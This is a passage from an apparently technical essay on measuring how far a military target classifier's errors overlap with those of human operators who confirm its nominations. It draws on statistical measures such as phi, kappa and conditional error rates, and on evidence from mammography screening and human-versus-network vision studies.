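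P(reader fails, given that the software succeeds) + P(software fails) × t.

If t is zero, the software's failures make no difference to the reader's failure rate in that class. If t is one, the reader is right exactly when the software is. Strigini and colleagues illustrated the model with hypothetical values that they considered realistic in scale:

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
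| Share of cases in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Software misses the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses it when the software has missed it | 18% | 90% |
| Reader misses it when the software has marked it | 14% | 40% |
| Difference between the reader's two rates (t) | 0.04 | 0.50 |

With these values, the reader and software together miss 18.9% of cancers in the field. Reducing the software's failures on easy cases tenfold lowers that only to 18.7%. The same reduction on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%, even though easy cases are nine times as common.

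A developer who looked only at the software's own accuracy would choose the wrong improvement. The change to easy cases cuts the software's average failure rate from 10.4% to 4.7%, while the change to difficult cases cuts it only to 6.7%. But readers find most easy cancers whether or not the software marks them, so better marks on those cases help little. Even with perfect software, the combined failure rate would be 16.6% unless the readers also improved, because readers miss some of the cancers that the software marks.

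The same thing happens in the targeting example. If developers cut the classifier's errors on plain objects tenfold, wrong nominations fall from 290 to 209, but uncaught misidentifications fall only from 102 to 100. If they cut its errors on ambiguous objects tenfold instead, only 12 uncaught misidentifications remain.

The benefit of training operators also depends on which errors it prevents. If a course prevents 90 of their 680 errors, they accept about one fewer wrong nomination when all 90 concern plain objects, but 18 fewer when all 90 concern ambiguous objects, because the classifier wrongly nominates ambiguous objects twenty times as often as plain ones.

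Target confirmation is simpler to model than screening because an operator who only reviews nominations can't approve an attack on a civilian object that the classifier never nominated, whereas a reader can miss a cancer that the software has marked. The rate of uncaught misidentifications is therefore the average of p_M(x) × r(x), where r(x) is the conditional acceptance rate for class x. If the nomination doesn't influence the operator, and the classifier and operator err independently within each class, r(x) equals p_H(x) and the covariance formula gives this average. If seeing the box on the screen raised acceptance of ambiguous objects from 50% to 60%, the total number of uncaught misidentifications would rise from 102 to 122.

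Real screening data also show that averages can hide effects on individual cases. In a British trial, 50 experienced readers examined 180 cases with and without computer-aided detection software. On average, the software made no significant difference to how many cancers they found or how many healthy patients they recalled. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, reanalysed the data by case difficulty and found that the software affected decisions in different directions depending on whether its marks were correct. They argued that average failure rates matter less than how often the software fails on the cases that an unaided reader would also get wrong.

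### Differences within a class

The figure of 102 depends on the assumption that the classifier and the operators err independently within each class. This is doubtful for a class as broad as "ambiguous objects", which includes both a lorry with its number plate showing and one under a tree at dusk.

Suppose the 1,000 ambiguous objects consist of two groups of 500. In the harder group, the classifier errs on 35% of objects and operators on 80%. In the easier group, the rates are 5% and 20%. The averages for the whole class are still 20% and 50%, but the classifier and the operator are now both wrong about 145 objects instead of 100 (140 in the harder group and 5 in the easier one). A tester who treated the class as uniform would underestimate the number of uncaught errors by almost a third.

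Mixing the groups can also make the classifier seem to influence operators when it doesn't. Operators in this example would err on 73% of the ambiguous objects that the classifier wrongly nominated, but on 44% of the other ambiguous objects. Someone comparing those rates might conclude that the nominations had swayed the operators, even if the operators had never seen the nominations. Strigini and colleagues likewise warn that a large value of t may mean that the reader relies on the software, or that the class combines easy cases with hard ones.

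Narrower classes reduce the problem but contain fewer objects, so the tester's estimates for each become less certain. The formula also needs realistic proportions of plain and ambiguous objects. Doubling the share of ambiguous objects would almost double the uncaught errors, even if neither judge became less accurate on either class.

### Confirmation can help without complementarity

The operator's check is still useful when the covariance is positive, though weaker than it would be if the errors were independent. In the 10,000-object example, operators stop 188 of 290 wrong nominations, or 65%. Similarly, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), later work by Hatton showed that using several versions of a program can still usefully improve reliability when their failures are not independent.

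Researchers who study human-machine teams often use a stricter standard, complementarity, which requires the team to outperform both the human alone and the machine alone. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, proved that a team can meet this standard even if the same cases are harder for both members.

The proof is a numerical example with two equally common classes. On the harder class, the human's average error is 1.48 and the algorithm's is 0.53. On the easier class, the errors are 0.02 and 0.47. The team's average error is 0.45, compared with 0.75 for the human alone and 0.50 for the algorithm alone. Both members find the same class harder, but the team does better than either because it relies mostly on the more accurate member for each class, the algorithm for the harder one and the human for the easier one.

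Donahue and colleagues also proved that complementarity is impossible if one member is at least as good as the other in every class. In the targeting example, the classifier has a lower error rate than the operator on both plain objects (1% against 2%) and ambiguous objects (20% against 50%). The theorem therefore seems to mean that adding the operator cannot improve on the classifier.

But the theorem assumes that the team's error rate in each class lies between those of its two members. When the operator must confirm each nomination, the team misidentifies a civilian object only if the classifier nominates it and the operator accepts. The team's error rate on ambiguous civilian objects is therefore 10%, lower than either member's, so the theorem doesn't apply to uncaught misidentifications.

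Operators also reject some correct nominations, which increases the number of missed targets. Suppose there are 2,000 real targets as well as the 10,000 civilian objects. The classifier nominates 1,800 of the targets, and operators wrongly reject 360 of those. The classifier alone makes 490 errors, of which 290 are misidentifications and 200 are missed targets. With operator confirmation, there are 662 errors, of which 102 are uncaught misidentifications and 560 are missed targets.

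The team makes more errors in total than the classifier alone, so it fails the test of complementarity when all errors count equally, but it misidentifies 188 fewer civilian objects. If one misidentification counts as much as two missed targets, the team performs better than the classifier. Whether the team shows complementarity therefore depends on how the evaluator weights the two kinds of error, but the number of uncaught misidentifications is the same under any weighting.

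In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) derive a threshold for the correlation between human and machine errors. They argue that below it, some way of combining the human's and machine's answers and confidence scores can outperform either alone, and that above it none can. They report that, on a set of everyday photographs, human-machine pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% on average, while those above it gained almost nothing.

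The published formula doesn't work for accurate judges. According to a footnote, it is exact only for judges who perform near chance and whose evidence is equally variable. The judges in the targeting example correctly classify 97.1% and 93.2% of civilian objects, and for them the formula gives a correlation threshold of about 12.7, although no correlation can exceed 1. The paper's own illustration gives a threshold of 0.8 for two judges who are each 80% accurate, but the formula yields 3.2.

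The theory also covers only rules that combine two existing answers with their confidence scores. It excludes discussion that leads to new answers and has no term for operators changing their judgement after seeing the nomination. Even a valid threshold would concern only whether the team can beat its better member. If the team cannot, the operator could still prevent most of the attacks on civilians that the classifier's errors would otherwise cause.

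## Designing a test that can reveal shared errors

The error rates in the 10,000-object example were invented. To measure the real rates, a tester must know, for every object in a test, whether the classifier got it wrong and whether operators did. Military testing rarely aims to collect this information. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observed that it has concentrated on the technical product's performance and reliability, not on how the product works with its operators.

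In two US Air Force experiments from the 1990s, researchers collected most of the data that a test of shared errors needs, but reported their results as averages. Turner (1995), in *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task*, showed twelve people infrared video of military ground targets, filmed on low-level flights. Another laboratory was already using the same footage to test target-recognition software. See, Davis and Kuperman (1997), in *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar*, asked twelve observers to find a missile launcher in radar images, with and without boxes that software had drawn around likely targets.

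### Defining the error and the classes of object

Before collecting data, the tester has to define exactly what counts as an uncaught misidentification, including how long operators may look, whether "unsure" counts as a rejection, and how close a box must be to an object to count as nominating it.

*Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) describes the usual way of scoring recognition software for the US Army. The evaluator marks an error region around each real target and counts every detection outside those regions as a false alarm. This method scores a bush mistaken for a target the same as a farmer mistaken for one. A tester who wants to know how often civilians are mistaken for targets must also record what each false alarm was.

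The tester should also list the classes of object in advance and define them by features that don't depend on anyone's answers, such as distance, light, the type of vehicle, or how much of a person is hidden. If "ambiguous" means "fooled the operators", operators will do badly on ambiguous objects by definition. Classes drawn up after the results are little better, because a tester with enough features to choose from can usually find one grouping in which the classifier and the operators fail together and another in which they don't.

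There is also a commercial reason to agree on the list early. According to Ratches, the choice of scenes to represent real operations is usually "a major bone of contention" between government evaluators and industrial developers. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) requires manufacturers to describe test methods and data specified in advance, and to include enough cases from each important subgroup to estimate performance in that subgroup.

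### Matched pairs

Suppose operators answer "rifle" for 80% of the shovels in a test. They may be unable to tell the two objects apart, or they may notice a difference but answer "rifle" on slight suspicion. To find out which, the tester films the same person twice, in the same place and pose, at the same distance, once with a shovel and once with a rifle. If operators also answer "rifle" for 80% of the rifles, they are not distinguishing the objects. If they answer "rifle" for 99% of the rifles, they see some difference but lean heavily towards "rifle". Clothing and background cannot explain the gap, because both are the same in each pair.

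Running a classifier on the same pairs makes them more informative. If the classifier labels both pictures "rifle" and most operators identify both correctly, the pictures contain enough detail and the operators can catch this kind of mistake. If the operators also label both "rifle", the detail may be missing, or the operators and the classifier may be misinterpreting it in the same way. Sharper versions of the same pictures can help decide between these explanations.

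Researchers who rate night-vision equipment have made image sets of this kind for years. Adomeit (2012), in *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects*, recorded one person holding 13 different objects at chest height, at four distances. The objects included an AK-47, an axe and a shovel, and 17 observers tried to name them with no time limit. *Probability of identification of small hand-held objects for electro-optic forward-looking infrared systems* (2006) used 12 objects, from harmless to potentially lethal, seen from 12 angles in visible light and two infrared bands. These experiments measured how well people could identify objects through particular sensors. A tester could adapt either one to look for shared errors by running a classifier on the same pictures and comparing its answers with the observers'.

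One volunteer in one pose is not enough, however. Adomeit called for further work with other angles, other ways of carrying the object, and movement. Bergström, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020) ran a night trial with eight objects in woodland, reported in *Assessing handheld object ID performance of digital night vision VNIR/LWIR fusion*, and warned against drawing general conclusions from a single task and scene.

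Vehicles are harder to match than hand tools. See and colleagues used a real Soviet Scud-B launcher. The Air Force parked a German MAN truck nearby as a lookalike because it resembled the launcher in size, number of axles and engine position. But the launcher was about 13 metres long and the truck about 9, and the researchers told observers that length was the launcher's most prominent feature. A tester could make a closer pair by fitting out one truck first for farm work and then for military use.

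When a wall hides whatever a person is holding, the two pictures in a pair may look identical. No judge can do better than guess on such pairs, but they still belong in the test because the answers show which way each judge guesses.

### Where the truth comes from

A tester who stages the scenes knows the correct answers without relying on anyone's reading of the picture. Turner took the true positions of the targets from survey plots made for the flights, and See and colleagues used a report on where the vehicles had stood.

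If analysts label the same images instead, the answer key contains their mistakes, just as training labels do. Using several analysts and discarding the images on which they disagree makes matters worse. Suppose three analysts label each image independently, with the error rates of the operators in the 10,000-object example. On plain objects, where each errs 2% of the time, all three agree on 94% of images and are almost always right. On ambiguous objects, where each errs half the time, they agree on only 25%, so the tester discards three quarters of the ambiguous images, and half of the remaining labels are wrong. If the analysts share visual habits, they agree more often, so more images with wrong labels stay in the test.

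Medical researchers use both approaches. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, 18 radiologists read breast scans with and without software. The researchers confirmed the 110 cancers by biopsy and counted a scan as normal only after at least a year of follow-up. According to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, researchers also commonly have a separate group of expert clinicians supply the reference answers. Experts can't supply information the image lacks, but they are a reasonable source when the image contains the answer and they have more time or skill than the people under test.

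Outside knowledge can also come from a tracker on a vehicle, its owner's records or a person who inspects it on the ground. Real strikes are a less useful source because investigators mostly look into those reported as harming civilians. A set of investigated strikes therefore leaves out the errors that nobody noticed and the nominations that operators rightly rejected.

With computer-generated scenes, testers know exactly what each object is and can easily produce matched pairs. But Ratches reports that when Army researchers ran a recognition program on synthetic and real images, it detected targets about equally often in both, with very different false alarm rates. Unrealistic backgrounds were the likely cause. Misidentifying a civilian as a target is a false alarm, so synthetic images are least reliable for measuring the errors this test has to count.

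### Three conditions for the operator

The classifier and the operators must judge the same frames, each in the form they would receive in service. Turner could not fully do this, because the recordings preserved only about four fifths of the pilot's display resolution. If the classifier has the full sensor data while operators see a degraded copy, the test will exaggerate the operators' errors.

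The classifier judges each image once. Operators judge it under three conditions, and the tester asks them the same question each time. For the picture of the person with the shovel, the conditions are:

- **Operator alone:** the operator sees no answer from the software.
- **Correct answer:** the software's label is "unarmed person".
- **Wrong answer:** the software's label is "armed person".

The error rate of operators working alone on images that the classifier got wrong measures shared difficulty. The change in that rate when operators see the classifier's wrong label measures the label's influence. Some systems draw boxes only around objects they nominate as targets, so they correctly leave a shovel unmarked. Operators then need to know that the software has examined the image, because the missing box means that it found no target.

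A tester can attach a false "armed person" label to any image, and so can assign the conditions at random. But operators may easily reject a planted mistake that the real classifier would never make. To estimate the conditional acceptance rate, the tester must use only images that the classifier itself got wrong, and must therefore record the classifier's real answer as well as the label shown on the screen.

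#### Keeping operators from seeing a scene twice

An operator who has recognised the shovel may remember the scene when it returns with a different label. Medical studies often accept this risk and leave time between readings. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* notes that researchers often wait at least a month before a second reading of the same case. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* describes a cross-over design in which readers first see half the cases with software and half without, then swap after four weeks.

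Some studies control poorly for the effect of seeing the same images more than once. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read every chest X-ray four times, always without the software before with it. The researchers did not randomise the order of the cases or adjust for repeated exposure, so repeated viewing could explain part of any improvement. The observers in the radar experiment saw the same images with and without boxes in one session of about an hour and a half. See and colleagues balanced which set came first, which spreads the effect of memory over both conditions but doesn't remove it.

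A tester can show different versions of each scene to different groups of operators, so that no operator sees the same scene twice. Each scene has six versions, because the person holds either a shovel or a rifle and the operator sees a correct answer from the software, a wrong one or none. With six groups, group A sees scene 1 in the first version, scene 2 in the second and so on, while group B starts with the second version and group C with the third. After six scenes, each group has seen every version once. The images without an answer should form a separate block, because operators might otherwise not know whether a missing box means that the software found nothing or that it was switched off. Half of each group should do that block first.

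The drawback is that different people judge the same image in each condition, so some of the difference between conditions may come from the people. Randomly assigning a reasonable number of operators to the groups limits this effect.

#### Why some nominations must be correct

If every nomination in the test were wrong, an operator who rejected everything would get a perfect score, despite being useless in the field. Operators might also notice the pattern and stop looking at the images.

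With the six versions above, half the nominations are wrong, which may still make operators more suspicious than they would be at work. In the earlier example with 2,000 real targets, the classifier made 1,800 correct nominations and 290 wrong ones, so about one in seven was wrong. To match that proportion, the tester adds five more correct nominations for every six scenes. A test with 60 wrong nominations then needs about 360 correct ones.

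The radar experiment had a related limitation. Every image contained the launcher, and the observers knew that their task was to locate it, so they never had to decide whether a target was present. They could mistakenly choose the wrong object, but they could not reject a nomination without choosing another object.

### How many images and how many operators

Suppose operators reject all 60 of the classifier's wrong nominations in a test. Their true acceptance rate may still be above zero. If it were 5%, the chance of no acceptances in 60 independent trials would be 0.95⁶⁰, or just under 5%. A tester can rule out rates above about 5% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Medical researchers use a shortcut for this calculation called the rule of three. As *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains, if no events occur among n people, and n is above 30, the upper limit is about 3/n.

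*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If the 60 wrong nominations consist of 20 hidden people, 20 carried tools and 20 vehicles, a perfect record leaves an upper limit of about 14% on the error rate for each class. To lower each limit to 5%, the tester needs 60 wrong nominations in every class.

Operators may well accept about half of the wrong nominations of ambiguous objects, and then the tester wants a margin of error instead of an upper limit. For a rate p measured on n independent items, the 95% margin is about

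1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.5 and a margin of 10 percentage points, n is about 96. A result of 50% would then mean the true rate is probably between 40% and 60%.

These are numbers of wrong nominations, and obtaining them takes many more staged scenes. If the classifier wrongly nominates 20% of ambiguous civilian objects, the tester must stage about 300 of them to obtain 60 wrong nominations and about 480 to obtain 96. At an error rate of 1%, obtaining 60 wrong nominations of plain objects would take about 6,000 scenes. According to the FDA guidance, a trial for a rare disease in ordinary clinical conditions may similarly need too many patients. A tester with a limited budget should accept a rougher estimate for plain objects, since most uncaught misidentifications are likely to come from ambiguous ones.

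The calculations above require independent items, so they don't hold if a test saves money by showing fewer images to more operators. Twenty operators' answers about the same blurred shovel are not independent. Let ρ be the correlation between different operators' answers to the same image. It is 0 if one operator's answer doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if all operators always agree. If half of all answers are acceptances and ρ is 0.5, then when one operator accepts a nomination, the next has a 75% chance of accepting it too.

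With m operators per image, N judgements carry about as much information as

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For ρ = 0.5, this gives:

| Images | Operators per image | Total judgements | Equivalent independent judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 167 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 190 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 1,333 |

At this correlation, judgements of 100 images can never be equivalent to more than 200 independent judgements, however many operators take part. Spreading the same 2,000 judgements over 1,000 images instead of 100 gives the tester the equivalent of seven times as many independent judgements. Similarly, if 20 operators all reject the same three wrong nominations, the tester has 60 rejections but the equivalent of only about six independent judgements, far too few for the 5% limit.

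The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and a small pilot test can give a better figure. The formula also ignores differences between operators. A few unusually careful people could make a system look safer than it is, so the tester still needs enough operators to represent those who will do the job. None of the observers in the radar experiment had operational experience with radar, whereas ten of Turner's twelve subjects had worked with infrared images.

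Images can be correlated too. See and colleagues made their 180 test images from only 87 originals, partly by flipping eleven images left to right. All 180 showed the same three vehicles at three sites. Successive video frames are even more clearly correlated, so a tester should count them as one scene.

### Selecting only failures and pooling classes

Testing operators only on images that the classifier got wrong makes people seem far better than the software at recognising objects, even when they are less accurate overall. A tester may select images this way because wrong nominations are rare. In the 10,000-object example, the classifier gets 290 images wrong, and operators judging alone get 188 of those right, although the classifier is more accurate on both plain and ambiguous objects. Selecting only the 680 images that operators got wrong has the opposite effect, because the classifier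 is right about 578 of them.

A test set containing only the classifier's failures also can't reveal shared difficulty. In the example, operators err on 35% of the classifier's failures but only about 6% of the other images. Without those other images, the 35% might mean that the operators are poor at the task in general.

*Improved Cancer Detection Using Artificial Intelligence* tested software on 90 mammograms in which radiologists had missed a cancer and 32 normal mammograms. This is a sensible way to test whether software can help with difficult cases, but any gain would probably overstate the gain in ordinary screening, where a much smaller share of cases are human errors that software could correct.

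The tester can save effort without this distortion. Suppose the classifier judges 480 staged civilian scenes and gets 96 wrong. The tester shows operators all 96 and a random quarter of the other 384, then counts each answer from that quarter four times when calculating the operators' overall error rate.

Pooling the classes causes a different problem by making the result depend on the case mix. With the error rates in the example, operators accept 35% of all wrong nominations when 10% of the civilian objects are ambiguous. The figure falls to 10% if 1% are ambiguous and rises to 48% if half are, although the classifier and the operators are no better or worse in any of these tests. A developer could obtain almost any figure in that range by choosing how many buses to include.

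The radar experiment shows how pooling can make shared difficulty look like influence. In a third of the images with boxes, the software put all four boxes on background. Observers found the launcher in 71% of those trials, compared with 79% of trials without boxes, and See and colleagues concluded that false boxes were worse than no help. But the 79% is an average over all 180 images, while the 71% comes only from the 60 on which the software failed, and those may have been harder for everyone.

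The groups of images do seem to have differed in difficulty. At the site with the least vegetation, observers always found the launcher when all the boxes were false, but found it 95% of the time on average without boxes. False boxes are unlikely to have helped, so these images were probably easier than the others from that site. The observers had also judged the same 60 images without boxes, so the researchers could have separated the effect of the boxes from the difficulty of the images by comparing the two sets of answers image by image.

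### Recording every answer

The tester can make these comparisons only by keeping a separate record of every judgement. Each record should include the scene, the object's class and true identity, the classifier's real label and score, the label shown on the screen, the operator, and the operator's answer, confidence and response time. Scenes in a matched pair should share a number.

Turner's equipment came close to this in 1995. Subjects touched the screen wherever they saw a target, and a computer logged which target, if any, lay under each touch. But the published results are averages, such as the share of targets that people found at each range. Turner planned to compare these figures with the software's in later work, one range at a time. Comparing the logged touches with the software's detections on the same video could have shown whether people and software missed the same targets,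 which averages cannot show.

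## Measuring the overlap when the operator judges alone

A tester can measure the overlap mostly by counting if they have kept every judgement that operators made alone, including those on civilian objects that the classifier never nominated.

### Counting the joint errors

With the error rates of the 10,000-object example, the objects fall into four groups:

| | Operator wrong | Operator right | Total |
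|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 102 | 188 | 290 |
| Classifier right | 578 | 9,132 | 9,710 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

If several operators judge each image, the tester should make a separate table like this for each operator and average the results. A majority vote would hide individual errors, which matter when one person confirms each nomination.

Real targets need a separate table because a joint error on them is a missed target, and the overlap may differ from the overlap on non-targets. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports that when AI models approve or reject work, the correlation between two models' errors can differ between good and bad cases.

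As before, m is the classifier's error rate, h the operator's, and J the joint error rate. Let A be the share of objects on which they are both right or both wrong, and E the value of A that independent errors would produce, which is mh + (1 − m)(1 − h). Four measures of overlap follow:

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Excess joint error | J − mh | 0.0082 (82 objects) |
| Phi coefficient | (J − mh) / √(m(1 − m)h(1 − h)) | 0.19 |
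| Kappa | (A − E) / (1 − E) | 0.18 |
| Conditional error rate | J / m | 35% |

The excess joint error is the covariance from the earlier formula, 102 joint errors minus the 20 expected under independence. Phi converts it into an ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. The classifier and the operator are both right or both wrong on 92.3% of objects, while independent judges with the same accuracies would agree on 90.7%. Kappa is this 1.6-point difference divided by the 9.3 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement.

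The conditional error rate is the operator's error rate on the objects that the classifier got wrong, which is 35% (102 out of 290). The classifier's error rate on the objects that the operator got wrong is only 15% (102 out of 680). In a test report, "the share of errors in common" could refer to either rate unless it is clear whose errors are the denominator.

### Why phi and kappa look small

A phi of 0.19 suggests two nearly unrelated judges. Yet operators err on 35% of the classifier's failures, against 6.8% of all objects.

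Phi and kappa depend on all four groups in the table, so the operator's 578 harmless errors on objects that the classifier never nominates lower both measures. If better training eliminated all 578, phi would rise to 0.59 and kappa to 0.51, even though the same 102 misidentifications would still get past the operator and the conditional error rate would still be 35%. Someone who read only phi and kappa would think that the training had made the check worse.

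Phi and kappa also cannot reach 1 when the two judges have different error rates. If operators accepted all 290 wrong nominations and made 680 errors in total, phi would be only 0.64 and kappa 0.58, even though the check would catch none of the wrong nominations.

The link between phi and the conditional error rate is

P(O | C) = h + φ × √(h(1 − h)(1 − m)/m).

When the classifier's errors are rare, m is small and the square root is large. In the example it is about 1.46, so a phi of 0.19 adds 28 percentage points to the operator's error rate of 6.8%. If both judges erred on half of all objects, the square root would be 0.5, and the same phi would raise the operator's error rate only from 50% to about 60%.

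A test report should therefore give the conditional error rate beside the operators' overall error rate, with the counts behind both. With 290 wrong nominations, each judged by one operator, the 35% rate has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Phi and kappa are more useful for showing which of two similarly accurate classifiers, tested on the same images, makes errors more like the operators'.

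### No correlation within a class

The tester should also make a table for each class of object. In the example, the correlation then vanishes:

| | Plain objects | Ambiguous objects |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Classifier wrong | 90 | 200 |
| Operator wrong | 180 | 500 |
| Both wrong | 1.8 | 100 |
| Both wrong if errors were independent | 1.8 | 100 |
| Phi | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional error rate | 2% | 50% |

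The 82 excess joint errors appear only when the classes are pooled, so they come entirely from shared difficulty. Of the classifier's 290 errors, 200 are on ambiguous objects, so an object it misjudges is probably ambiguous, and operators often misjudge ambiguous objects too. If the object is already known to be ambiguous, the classifier's error doesn't help predict whether the operator will also be wrong.

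The zeros follow from the assumption that errors are independent within each class. With the earlier split of the ambiguous objects into an easier and a harder half, phi within the class is about 0.23. A clearly positive value gives the tester a reason to look for a feature, such as distance or light, that separates the hard objects from the easy ones.

A phi of zero within a class doesn't make the check safe for that class, as the 50% for ambiguous objects shows.

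### Early comparisons of people and networks

Vision researchers have measured this overlap on everyday pictures, mainly to find out whether neural networks recognise objects the way people do. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), people and networks classified blurred and noisy photographs. People's errors generally did not correlate significantly with the networks' errors. Blur impaired people's performance more than noise did, while noise impaired the networks more.

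Kappa became the standard measure in this field after *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) applied it to people and networks under the name "error consistency". Most of the human data came from the shape and texture experiment described earlier. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The pictures included 160 line drawings, 160 silhouettes and 1,280 images that combined one object's shape with another's texture. Sixteen standard networks classified the same pictures.

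On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, kappa between people and ResNet-50 averaged 0.068, compared with 0.331 between two people and 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the brain's visual system. Agreement between people and networks was also close to chance on line drawings, and more accurate networks agreed with people no more closely on either type of picture. The researchers concluded that people and networks very likely used different strategies.

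The choice of pictures probably produced some of this disagreement, because people and the networks of that period tended to classify a picture differently when its shape and texture suggested different objects. On silhouettes, which have no texture, the networks that were more accurate on ordinary photographs also made errors more like people's.

Another early result is consistent with the low kappas. *Comparing object recognition in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2021) found correlations of 0.03 to 0.13 between human accuracy and that of three networks, while two of the networks had a correlation of 0.55 with each other.

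### Larger models

As models have grown, their errors have become more like people's on some kinds of picture. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of distorted pictures, using 85,120 human answers. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets, though people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second.

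On 12 of the sets, including pictures with altered contrast, false colours or added noise, more accurate models did not match people more closely in which pictures they got wrong. On the other five, more accurate models did make more human-like errors, and accuracy predicted kappa almost perfectly. These five sets contained sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, pictures with conflicting shape and texture, and pictures blurred by removing fine detail. The models with the most human-like errors were trained on hundreds of millions of images. On sketches, some of them agreed more with people than with standard networks.

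Blurred pictures and silhouettes are probably the closest of the 17 sets to what a drone operator sees, because a distant vehicle on an infrared screen lacks fine detail and may be little more than an outline. If the pattern extends to such images, a more accurate classifier will make fewer errors, but operators will catch a smaller share of those that remain. Nobody appears to have tested this on military images.

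Later models still differ from people. *LAION-C* (2025), a set of distorted pictures for testing models trained on web images, reports kappas between models and people of 0.15 to 0.45. Based on these values, the paper describes the remaining behavioural differences as quite large.

For the purpose of operator confirmation, the same values are much less reassuring. This table shows what various kappas would mean if the classifier erred on 2.9% of civilian objects and operators on 6.8%, as in the 10,000-object example:

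| Kappa | Where the value comes from | Operators' error rate on the classifier's failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 7% |
| 0.07 | People and ResNet-50, conflicting shape and texture | 18% |
| 0.15 | Lowest value in *LAION-C* | 31% |
| 0.45 | Highest value in *LAION-C* | 79% |
| 0.58 | Highest possible at these error rates | 100% |

These figures show that overlap "little above chance" on the kappa scale can still more than double the operator's error rate. They are not predictions, because a kappa measured on pictures that people and models often get wrong may not hold where errors are rare.

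### How uncertain a kappa is

Most of these studies reported kappa without a margin of error. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) calculates one with the bootstrap. A computer draws pictures at random from the test, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, then recalculates kappa. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. In a targeting test, the computer should draw whole scenes, along with every operator's answer to each.

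With 400 pictures, a 95% interval for kappa spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the difference that the 2021 study found between human pairs and human-machine pairs. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed that study's data, which combine many such measurements, people still agreed more with one another than with any model, but each model's interval overlapped that of the next model in the ranking. A developer who claims that one classifier's errors are less like people's than another's should therefore show that the difference exceeds the uncertainty.

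Klein and colleagues also worked out what kappa means when two judges are equally accurate. If one judge copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a fixed share of pictures and answers independently on the rest, kappa equals the share copied. When the judges' accuracies differ, kappa also depends on the size of the difference. In the 2020 silhouette experiment, people were right 75% of the time and networks 54%, so kappa for a pair with those accuracies could not have exceeded about 0.56, however similar their errors. Two people usually have closer accuracies, which explains part of the gap in kappa between human pairs and human-machine pairs.

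For a reliable kappa, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 pictures and an accuracy of about 75%, and no more than 90%. Small samples tend to underestimate kappa, and nearly perfect accuracy leaves too few errors to compare. If one judge makes no errors, kappa is zero whatever the other does.

The judges in the 10,000-object example correctly identify 97.1% and 93.2% of civilian objects, so both exceed the recommended limit. A tester could make the whole test harder, but the pooled figures would then describe a different mix of cases from that in the field. It is better to calculate kappa for the ambiguous objects alone, where the classifier is right 80% of the time and operators 50%, and to use conditional error rates for everything else.

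### Correlated confidence on noisy photographs

A two-by-two table does not distinguish a judge who was certain from one who was nearly wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) also used confidence in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They added four levels of noise to 1,200 photographs of everyday objects, producing 4,800 images. They had 145 people classify the images into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Every image received at least six human answers. Five networks, with varying amounts of extra training on the noisy images, classified the same set.

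In the model, each judge has a hidden score for every possible label of an image, and the latent correlation is the correlation between two judges' scores. The estimated latent correlation was about 0.4 for a person and a network, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. All six people correctly identified some images that at least four of the five networks got wrong, and there were also images that most networks recognised and almost everyone misjudged.

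The errors of a network and a person were thus less correlated than those of two networks or two people, but they were far from independent. The figure of 0.4 is for images with the same low level of noise. Noise made both people and networks less accurate, so a test that mixed clear and noisy images would contain more shared difficulty than this figure reflects.

Latent correlations and phi are on different scales. The tetrachoric correlation, a latent correlation estimated from a two-by-two table, assumes that each judge errs when a hidden, normally distributed tendency crosses a threshold. In the 10,000-object example, it is about 0.5, while phi is 0.19. Two studies could therefore report 0.5 and 0.19 for the same overlap if they used different correlations. According to the 2026 study of AI committees, the tetrachoric correlation can't be estimated for a judge who approves or rejects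 nearly everything. That could rule it out for operators who accept almost every nomination.

### From everyday pictures to targets

In studies of pictures, human and machine errors usually overlap more than independence would predict, but the overlap is far from complete. Two networks usually share more errors with each other than either shares with a person, so an operator is likely to catch some targeting mistakes that a second classifier would repeat. Because the overlap varies with the model and the kind of image, a low overlap measured for one classifier in 2020 is weak evidence that its successor's will also be low.

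*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* reports that both people and networks did worse on images that human labellers had taken longer to label or had disagreed about. The networks' confidence and their agreement with one another were much worse predictors of human errors. Testers choosing classes of object may therefore find the images that mislead operators better from the hesitation of a separate panel of people than from a classifier's low confidence.

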